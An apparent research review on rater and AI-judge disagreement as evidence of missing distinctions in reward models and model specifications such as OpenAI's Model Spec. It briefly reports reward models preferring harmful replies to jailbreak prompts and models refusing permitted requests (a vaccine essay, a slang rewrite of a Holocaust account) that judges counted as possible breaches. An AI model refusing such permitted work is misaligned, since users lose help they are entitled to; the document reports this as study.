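A predicted spread of scores can be useful even to a system that doesn't know what people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of the pairs. The two distributional models, which predict a range of scores for each reply, did so in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs when they compared mean scores,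 but in 20.3% and 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range. With the latter method, they were at most two points less accurate than the standard model in judging helpfulness.

The spread of an individual reply is hard to interpret because comparisons don't determine the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. (This doesn't affect r², because both of its parts grow by the same factor.) They prove that two extra labels per reply determine the scale, one for whether the reply clears a low standard of quality and one for whether it clears a high standard. For example, if a reply has an 84% chance of clearing a standard set at 0 and a 50% chance of clearing one set at 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be about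 1. The method improved reward models on four datasets with split votes, but the extra labels came from other reward models and from language models, which may lack the same distinction.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreements between annotators in two collections of chatbot comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs for which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

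The researchers read 100 of these disagreements from each collection and listed ten sources of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more from each collection and agreed moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A disagreement can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
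| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

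More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified request. For example, when one person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word reply was better. The annotators weigh length differently, but a reward model can easily measure it, so this disagreement doesn't suggest that the model lacks a concept.

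Disagreement over underspecified requests is closer to what a missing distinction would produce. When a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one reply described the server and the other imitated its command prompt. The better reply depends on what the user wanted, which the model couldn't see. But the annotators couldn't see it either, so they probably disagreed because they guessed differently.

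How much each source contributes to disagreement also depends on the prompts. Safety and different ways of refusing account for a good share of the disagreements in MultiPref and none in the HelpSteer2 sample. Neither column of the table is therefore a reliable estimate for other data.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among annotators. One model, trained on combined five-point ratings, scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was still 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred different replies, compared with 0.86 when most called a tie. Models that gave each reply a single score were slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs that strongly divided annotators (0.40 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help.

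Siththaranjan and colleagues' method did only a little better than chance on these real disagreements, scoring 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. It was also much less accurate than the other models at predicting which reply people preferred. Zhang and colleagues improved it by using the strength of each preference, including ties, and accounting for people's tendency to give similar replies similar scores. Their version scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These results are a more realistic guide than the large drop in r² on relabelled data. A reward model can learn to identify some of the replies that divide people, but it will miss many.

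### What combining the judgments hides

Many teams reduce several raters' judgments to a majority vote before training. In the divided panel, 47.5% of raters on average object to a broken confidence. With three raters per case, the majority objects to about 46% of these disclosures, depending largely on who judges them, but with a very large panel it objects to almost none. The training labels then look consistent and no longer show the disagreement that might have revealed the distinction.

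Keeping every vote may not be enough to explain why evaluators disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses comparisons in which anonymous annotators must pick one of two options. An even split could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, from people who all answer inconsistently, or from people who have no preference and pick at random because they must answer. All three produce the same votes, so even unlimited data of this kind cannot show which one caused the split.

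Two changes to the questionnaire can. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking the same person the same question twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts, through the relation

disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ/2,

where τ is the variance between people's average answers, with the two possible answers coded as +1 and −1. In the divided panel, two raters disagree on about 50% of the broken confidences. A single rater who judges the same one twice gives different answers about 14% of the time. The difference of 36 points means that τ is about 0.72, so most of the disagreement is lasting. If all the raters care about confidences, both figures are 18% and τ is zero, although the assistant is missing the same distinction.

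Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and they assume a person's two answers are independent. People who remember their earlier answer will seem more consistent than they are, which inflates τ. Lasting disagreement may arise because people hold different values or because they understood the task differently.

Forcing people to choose one reply can also make them seem to disagree more than they do. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI replies to questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three replies to each prompt and could accept any number of them. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more replies each had support from at least two people. Training that keeps only the most popular reply would discard the others. Replies in position C, for instance, came first on 14 prompts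 but had majority support on 73.

Chua and colleagues argue that several replies can be valid under different cultural or historical frames. Asked when Malaysia became independent, someone may reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the replies. If they had accepted each reply at random with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Chua and colleagues also report that people who accepted more replies did not tend to choose less popular ones, but random acceptance would produce no such tendency either. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted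 a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against a career, because it gave realistic options.

In 70% of the study's judgments, the participant found at least two of the three replies acceptable. If two people who would accept either reply have to pick one, they may pick differently, and the data will then show a conflict even though they agree that both replies are acceptable.

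### Error, plural values or a gap in the concepts

Researchers disagree about what a split vote means. Majority voting makes sense if the minority is mistaken, and some annotators do misread posts or overlook false statements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that other annotators answer without a settled preference. In both cases, combining more votes removes some of the noise.

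Trained, careful evaluators still disagree sometimes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts who tested the safety of AI systems for mental health. It attributes their disagreements to different clinical philosophies and argues that averaging cannot resolve them. If that is right, a combined score may represent a view that no expert holds.

Some researchers conclude that models should learn individual preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on combined preferences can't distinguish full agreement from an even split. Zhang and colleagues' results support this, at least for the single-score models they tested. But learning each person's preferences won't help much if the model lacks the feature those preferences depend on. The assistant, for example,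 improved only slightly when it knew who its raters were.

A split vote can reflect both differences in the raters' values and a gap in the system's concepts. The raters who disagree about the aunt's secret all know that it is a secret. They disagree because their values differ, so explaining the situation again would not make them agree. The assistant has a gap because it cannot tell which disclosures they will disagree about. Giving it a feature for confidentiality would help it predict the disagreement but would not resolve it.

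One more fact might settle the disagreement over the PostgreSQL request. If the user had said that they wanted to type commands and see the output, annotators who preferred the description would probably have changed their minds. But no extra fact about the two necklace replies would get everyone to agree on how long a reply should be. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by subject, not by whether another fact about the case would settle or predict them, so their percentages don't show how many come from missing distinctions.

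## Disagreement among AI models that apply the same written rules

AI companies write rules for their chatbots, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. AI models grade a new model's candidate replies against these rules, and developers use the grades to train it. Suppose a company trains three assistants on the rule "Pass on news that is true and useful to the person who receives it." When the cousin asks about the aunt, one assistant names the hospital, one suggests a phone call, and one checks with the user first. The rule doesn't cover information shared in confidence, so each assistant relies on whatever else it learned. The company can see from their disagreement where the rule may need another clause, even if nobody there has thought about confidentiality.

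The company could also ask a model to list what the rule is missing. However, *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), a paper about the technical rules for computer networks, cites evidence that chatbots are worse at finding what a text leaves out than at reading what it contains.

A gap in a written rule is evidence about a model's value concepts, but a distinction can be missing from the rule and present in the concepts, or the reverse. The assistant that suggested a phone call probably distinguishes confidences from other news, although its rule doesn't. The company could also add a clause about confidences and still have an assistant that ignores it.

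The connection is closest when people rely only on a judge's verdicts under the rule. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, give an example from content moderation. One user asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a colleague, and it refuses. Another asks for a summary of a public forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse aimed at a real person. Only the first conversation contains harmful intent, and only the second contains harmful content. If the rule provides a single label for harassment, both conversations may receive it, and anyone who sees only the label can't tell them apart. Berlin and Swanda therefore label intent and content separately.

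### A stress test of the Model Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for gaps on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that earlier researchers had extracted from conversations with Claude. For each pair, they had three models write a user request that made it hard to satisfy both values, as well as versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Removing refusals and unfinished attempts left over 410,000 scenarios.

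Twelve models then replied to the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible replies, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched every model's reply to one of these descriptions. The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations:

D = max(standard deviation on value 1, standard deviation on value 2).

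In one scenario, an internet company considers charging low-income communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Suppose five models receive these scores:

| Value | Scores of the five models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Social equity | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.79 |
| Business effectiveness | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.63 |

D is 1.79, above the researchers' cut-off of 1.5. D reaches the cut-off only if at least two models are three or more points apart, for example if one is neutral and the other is at an extreme.

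This score detects an even split better than a lone dissenter. If eleven models score 0 and the twelfth scores 5, D is only 1.38. A scenario could therefore fall below the cut-off even if one model notices something the other eleven miss. Zhang and colleagues examined outliers separately, and in many of their examples the outlier was at fault. Grok 4, for instance, told an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose.

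### What disagreement predicted

Zhang and colleagues tested the Model Spec with the five OpenAI models because OpenAI had trained only its own models to follow it. They used 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Model Spec, a scenario and a reply, and called the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

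| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | All twelve models disagreed widely | OpenAI models disagreed widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass, some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five models failed together 4.6 times as often in scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed as in random scenarios, which were also built around conflicts between values. When Zhang and colleagues grouped scenarios by level of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest. They argue that five very different replies should include at least one acceptable one, so if all five fail, the fault probably lies in the document.

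However, failures of every kind are more common when the models disagree. At least one reply failed in 23.9% of the random scenarios and in 82.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five replies failed in 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of the others. These percentages represent only 11 and 51 scenarios, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the increase in cases where all five replies failed therefore accompanies a general rise in failures, which difficult requests might cause even if the document had no gaps.

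In 77% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed, the judges passed some replies and failed others. Since they found at least one reply compliant, the simplest explanation is that some models hadn't followed the rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026) also point out in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that OpenAI has changed the Model Spec since it trained its older models, so some models may have learned different rules.

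The 17.9% of scenarios in which very different replies all passed are closer to what a missing distinction would produce. In one of them, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. A frightened person would care about that difference, but the judges found every reply compliant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Model Spec isn't detailed enough to separate better replies from merely acceptable ones.

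That conclusion depends partly on the question the judges had to answer. They could call a reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, but they couldn't rank two compliant replies, so this check would have missed any reasons the Model Spec might contain to prefer the more helpful refusal. A developer may also leave some choices open on purpose. To find out how many of the 17.9% involve missing distinctions, researchers would have to ask people whether the differences matter to them, and then ask judges whether the document favours either reply.

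### How far the judges agreed

The three judges often gave different verdicts on the same reply. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, with an average of 72%. Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The judges found a problem in about 40% of replies on average, so two judges who did so at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a group achieves:

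κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, so the judges achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disputes came from different interpretations of the rules, though they don't give a count. In one dispute, a parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The judge o3 found the response compliant because everything in it was correct. Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. The Model Spec asks for factual accuracy, but the judges disagreed about whether a response meets that standard if its statements are true but it leaves out something important. This looks like a missing distinction between inaccuracy and omission,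 which the judges' explanations come close to stating.

In another dispute, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal under a Model Spec principle that lets a model push back like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to it because the Model Spec also allows models to transform text that the user provides. Each side has a rule to support it, so the problem is which rule takes priority.

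### Conflicts between rules

The scenarios tend to expose conflicts of this kind because the researchers designed them to set one value against another. Zhang and colleagues often found that the Model Spec's instruction to assume good intentions clashed with its safety rules, for example when a user asked for risky information that might have a legitimate use in research. A document that covers both good faith and danger already contains the relevant concepts but lacks a way to choose between them.

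*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes studying this problem separately by keeping a list of principles fixed and changing only how their verdicts are combined, for instance by majority vote or by following the most accurate principle that applies. If the final decisions differ, the list leaves too much open, but none of the methods is necessarily wrong. A better method of combining truth and usefulness would still have left the three assistants without a rule about confidences.

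The test can also overlook missing distinctions because its 3,307 values come from Claude's original conversations. A distinction that Claude never expressed in them is unlikely to be among those values, so a scenario would involve it only by chance.

Forcing models to choose can also make them disagree. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". In abstract comparisons, the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. If a model that would answer neutrally has to pick, it may show a preference it doesn't consistently have, much as people do when they have to choose between two acceptable replies. The stress test allowed open-ended replies, so models could hedge, but hedging is harder when a user demands a one-sided paragraph with no caveats.

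### Faults in the reader

In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that models may diverge because of differences in training data or methods, and not only because of gaps in the Model Spec. They relied heavily on Claude models to score the replies. One of the compliance judges, o3, was also one of the five models being judged.

A judge can even contradict itself. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges a simplified Model Spec of 57 rules and 500 scenarios, a third of which came from the stress test. Each judge considered every rule separately and then all the rules together. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, so the two methods should give the same result. They conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and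 in 40% to 80% with all 57. In one scenario, a chatbot told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw the full list.

Random slips could explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags each rule 1% of the time would flag at least one of 57 rules in 44% of scenarios. But random slips don't explain why the judges became more lenient. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly on 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards finding fewer breaches in the full list. The judges in the stress test also read the whole document, so they may have disagreed in some cases because they gave weight to different rules.

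Liao and colleagues reduced the conflict by changing either the judge or the rules. Training one judge to match its own rule-by-rule verdicts lowered its rate of conflict from 71% to 38%. They also left the judge unchanged and used an automated process to rewrite the rules. Two rewritten versions, both with added exemptions and an explicit order of priority, removed the conflict in 18% and 21% of scenarios and introduced it in about 4%. The researchers therefore attribute the problem partly to the judge's reasoning and partly to the rules.

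Judges may also need instructions on how to read a rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open models judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. Few everyday requests have much to do with humanity's benefit, so the judges may have disagreed about whether the rule applied. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement usually fell when all the judges received the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly. The wording of the rules stayed the same, so this part of the disagreement came from the lack of a shared way to read them.

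Some patterns in models' answers have more trivial causes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested the idea that disagreement between models reveals missing knowledge. If it does, a model that gets one question wrong should tend to miss others that depend on the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model. When Ali rotated the order of the answers, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions.

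### Revising the rules to see whether models converge

If a missing distinction causes a disagreement, adding the distinction to the rules should reduce the disagreement. Berlin and Swanda tried this with definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts a change for a person to review. The harassment rules grew to more than 300 lines. The revised definitions explicitly exclude cases such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI itself.

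The researchers then tested the definitions on ChatGPT conversations that they hadn't used in the revisions. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 0.4 when they used the long rules. This roughly 57-fold reduction was the largest of the reductions. The test supports the claim that missing distinctions had caused disagreement better than the stress test does, because the researchers changed the rules and disagreement fell.

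Greater agreement doesn't by itself mean that the rules are better. Rules that never flagged anything would produce perfect agreement, and under the long rules the sample contained as few as 16 cases of harassment. Two models agree nearly all the time when almost every conversation is harmless, even if they flag different ones. However, the harassment rules seem to have become more accurate too. Their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.47 to 0.65 as the researchers revised them.

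Three leading models still produced 191 disagreements under the long rules. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample and found that most were ambiguous. The models cited different passages, each of them relevant, and a person could settle the matter only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Adding another exclusion may not help with these cases. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano had a different problem. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't, often because Nano had matched a harmful keyword and skipped the exclusions that followed, even though they drew the relevant distinction.

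OpenAI also revises its Model Spec because of "ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior", which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists among the usual causes of updates. The document doesn't attribute any particular change to the stress test, so the test's influence on the Model Spec is unclear.

OpenAI's compliance test shows another way to look for gaps. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 prompts covering the parts of the Model Spec that deal with text. Their grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole document and a short note on what compliance means for each prompt. For example, when a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and the user asks for three, the note specifies that only a single haiku complies. Guo and Wolfe found that the notes made grading more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec should be enough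 without them. They suggest that the notes could also help check whether models interpret the document as intended. If removing a note changes the grader's verdict, either the document is unclear at that point or the grader has misread it.

On this test, GPT-4o complied with 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking with 89%. The prompts are simple everyday requests, so these figures don't show whether newer models would do better on the conflicts in the stress test.

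### Agreement that comes from shared training

Models that apply the same rules can agree because they are all missing the same distinction, as can happen with ensembles of reward models. If the three assistants had learned from the same family messages, and nobody had marked what was confidential in them, all three might name the aunt's hospital.

In one stress-test case, agreement among the models hid a problem. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion, although the refusal seems to follow from the spec's rules on factual accuracy. They found the case because they checked the responses for compliance as well as disagreement.

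Using models from different companies makes shared gaps less likely, which is why Berlin and Swanda consider it necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The companies had not publicly stated any direct relationship between the two models. The errors of more accurate models also tended to be more similar, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a shared gap harder to notice.

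*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause. These figures probably overstate how many faults the models share. The paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because both are measured against the same outcomes.

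Comparing models with people can reveal some mistakes that the models share. Berlin and Swanda had three people and three models apply the same long rules to 392 test conversations. For non-violent crime, the people failed to reach a unanimous verdict on intent in 30.1% of conversations, and the models in 8.4%. The researchers reviewed all 91 cases where most of the people disagreed with most of the models about intent. They found that people often put a conversation in a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without applying the rules. In those cases the models' agreement seems to reflect a closer reading of the rules. But the review covered only cases where the two majorities differed, so it couldn't detect a gap that led people and models to the same verdict.

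## Telling a missing distinction from noise and other causes

People object to 13.5% of the assistant's true and useful disclosures, but a missing distinction is only one possible reason. The raters may be careless, the assistant may have the wrong model of how people choose, or the family may have changed its mind about privacy. Each cause needs a different repair. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five sources of trouble in data labeling, from annotators who don't follow the instructions to items that don't contain enough information to label. It cites evidence that managers often blame annotators for low agreement and refuse to pay them. If the item lacks a necessary fact, withholding pay penalizes the annotators without fixing the item.

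### Two judgments of the same disclosure

With one judgment per disclosure, the assistant's record can't show whether the objections are noise. A second, independent judgment of each disclosure can.

If the objections are noise, each rater has a 13.5% chance of objecting to any true and useful disclosure, so two raters would both object to about 1.8% (0.135²) of such disclosures.

With the hidden distinction, two raters both object to 81% of the broken confidences (0.9²) and 0.25% of other disclosures (0.05²). One disclosure in ten breaks a confidence, so the overall rate is

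0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.0025 = 8.3%.

| Judgments of the same disclosure | If objections are noise | With the hidden distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters object | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| One objects | 23.4% | 10.4% |
| Neither objects | 74.8% | 81.3% |

In a thousand disclosures, noise would produce about 18 double objections, and the hidden distinction about 83. The intraclass correlation (ICC) puts this difference on a standard scale. It is 0 if two judgments of the same case are no more alike than judgments of different cases, and 1 if they always match. With p as the overall objection rate,

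ICC = (P(both object) − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.065 / 0.117 ≈ 0.56.

The assistant's grouping loss is 0.065, and its total error is 0.117. A second judgment therefore lets the assistant estimate how much it is missing before anyone knows what the distinction is.

The evidence here is that raters agree more often than the assistant predicts. It expects two raters to disagree about 23.4% of disclosures, but they disagree about only 10.4%. A search for split votes would miss this. The repeated-judgments test is weaker when raters are divided. If only half of them care about confidences, two raters both object to 2.5% of disclosures, compared with 0.9% under noise, and the ICC falls to about 0.19.

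Statisticians use the same idea in the lack-of-fit test for regression. They measure the outcome several times under the same conditions and use the spread among these repeats as an estimate of pure error. If the averages lie further from the fitted line than pure error would allow, the model is wrong. For the assistant, the test compares variation between disclosures with variation between two judgments of one disclosure:

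F = (0.052 + 2 × 0.065) / 0.052 ≈ 3.5.

If the objections were noise, F would be close to 1.

The assistant can't use the textbook version unchanged, because it treats any two observations with the same feature values as repeats. A broken confidence and a harmless piece of news have the same values for truth and usefulness, so the difference between them would count as pure error. That version can show that a formula is too rigid, but a test for a missing feature needs raters who judge the same disclosure and know how the news reached the user. Raters who see only the text of the message can't tell which disclosures break a confidence, so their objections won't cluster.

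Real annotators can agree about this much on an uncommon answer. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one yes-or-no question in only 11.8% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41. For yes-or-no answers, kappa nearly equals the ICC, so two annotators would both say "yes" in about 5.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% by chance. The same annotators scored 0.85 on Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how rare an answer is, so figures from different measures can't be compared directly.

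Some of that agreement probably comes from features a model could already have. To detect a missing distinction, an investigator has to compare judgments among cases that the model scores alike, or subtract the agreement that the model predicts.

Extra agreement can also have a trivial cause. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators may share a mistaken assumption or misread an unclear instruction in the same way. If the instructions say to flag "medical information", two annotators may both flag every mention of a hospital, whether or not it is secret.

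Redesigning a task to raise agreement can remove a distinction. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team began labelling longer passages to improve agreement, so a claim about a woman's sexual behaviour counted only once even if the passage repeated it. She noted that hearing the claim five times would affect jurors more than hearing it once.

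### A wrong model of how people choose

Low situational confidence, the warning sign that Bobu and colleagues use, can also occur because the formula for noisy choice is wrong, as it seems to be for many people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. A full weighted sum best described the choices of only 40% of participants. The others simplified the problem, for example by choosing by a single attribute.

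Suppose the user always sends the more truthful draft, however small the difference. The noisy-choice formula predicts nearly even splits when two drafts are almost equally truthful, so these choices fit it badly even though no feature is missing.

Simple choices can help separate the two causes. An investigator could give the user pairs of drafts about public news that differ only in truth, some by a little and some by a lot. If the formula fails on these pairs, the choice model is probably the cause. If it works on them but fails when the news is secret, a missing feature is more likely.

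The repeated-judgments test largely avoids the problem because it doesn't use the noisy-choice formula. It assumes only that the raters judge independently and that the model has correctly identified which cases it treats alike.

### A feature that fails in a new setting

Suppose the assistant does have a feature for confidentiality, but learned it from emails in which people wrote "between you and me". The aunt gives her news by phone and doesn't use the phrase, so the feature stays at zero. The complaints that follow look the same as those a missing feature would cause.

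Lourenço and colleagues developed a test for the equivalent problem in robots. A robot may learn to keep away from a laptop but associate the rule with the laptop's position during training. When someone moves the laptop and then pushes the robot's arm away from it, none of the robot's features explains the push. The test checks whether one of them would have explained it in the old position:

1. The robot works out how far each object has moved since training.
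2. It shifts the original path and the corrected path back by that distance, to where the object used to be.
3. For each feature, it repeats the usual comparison between the actual push and the gentlest equivalent one, now on the shifted path.
4. If a feature explains the push, the robot moves that feature to the object's new position. If no feature does, it concludes that one is missing and asks the person for data to learn it.

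Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a vase. After the laptop moved, a correction left both of the robot's features at zero, so neither feature explained the correction. On the paths shifted back to the laptop's old position, the total for the laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot correctly inferred that the laptop feature should have moved with the laptop.

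The demonstration shows that the test can recognise a feature that failed to carry over. It didn't include a missing feature, so it doesn't show how often an old feature would happen to explain a push meant to correct for a missing one. The method also assumes that each correction concerns one feature. If the robot doesn't know which object moved, it has to try several possible shifts, which makes an accidental match more likely.

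An investigator could do something similar with text, where no object moves, by rewriting the aunt's phone call as an email that includes "between you and me". If the assistant now gives the disclosure a low score, it has the feature but doesn't apply it to phone calls. If the score doesn't change, the feature may be missing, or the assistant may give it no weight.

A feature can also be present but appear in too few examples for the system to learn its weight. More examples with secrets would then reduce the assistant's errors, but they wouldn't help an assistant without the feature.

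### Answers with no settled preference behind them

People often answer questions they have no opinion about. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish these non-attitudes from preferences people construct on the spot and from preferences they already hold. They searched PRISM, a collection of chatbot reply ratings, for people who had rated exactly the same reply more than once. In 44 cases, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

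The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, where a reply could reasonably strike someone as good or bad. In one case, a user asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a person rated the chatbot's neutral answer at 87 and later at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. These counts cover only the cases with large differences, and the researchers used their own judgment to decide whether each reply gave people a basis for a preference.

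Non-attitudes add noise, so two judgments of the same greeting shouldn't match more often than chance. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with because details of presentation can shift everyone's answers in the same direction. If a message begins with "Unfortunately", several raters may object to it for that reason, and the repeated-judgments test will show an extra correlation. Giving the raters different wordings of the same case reduces this risk.

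Researchers seldom ask the same person the same question twice to check that the answer is stable. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported a measure of this stability. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before asking again. Even stable answers don't prove that everyone understood the question as intended. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently answer a different question.

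How people read can give another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed with others more often (p = 0.002). Raters who hesitate over a case and then disagree may have no settled view, while raters who quickly give opposite answers are more likely to hold different values.

Discarding inconsistent annotators to remove noise can also skew the results. In PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the gap could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the more lenient annotators weren't necessarily wrong,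 and removing them could also remove a distinction that only they draw.

### A change of mind

People can also hold a clear preference and later change it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their past drinking and their number of dependent children. In each session, participants made 60 choices, and six of the scenarios appeared twice. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks.

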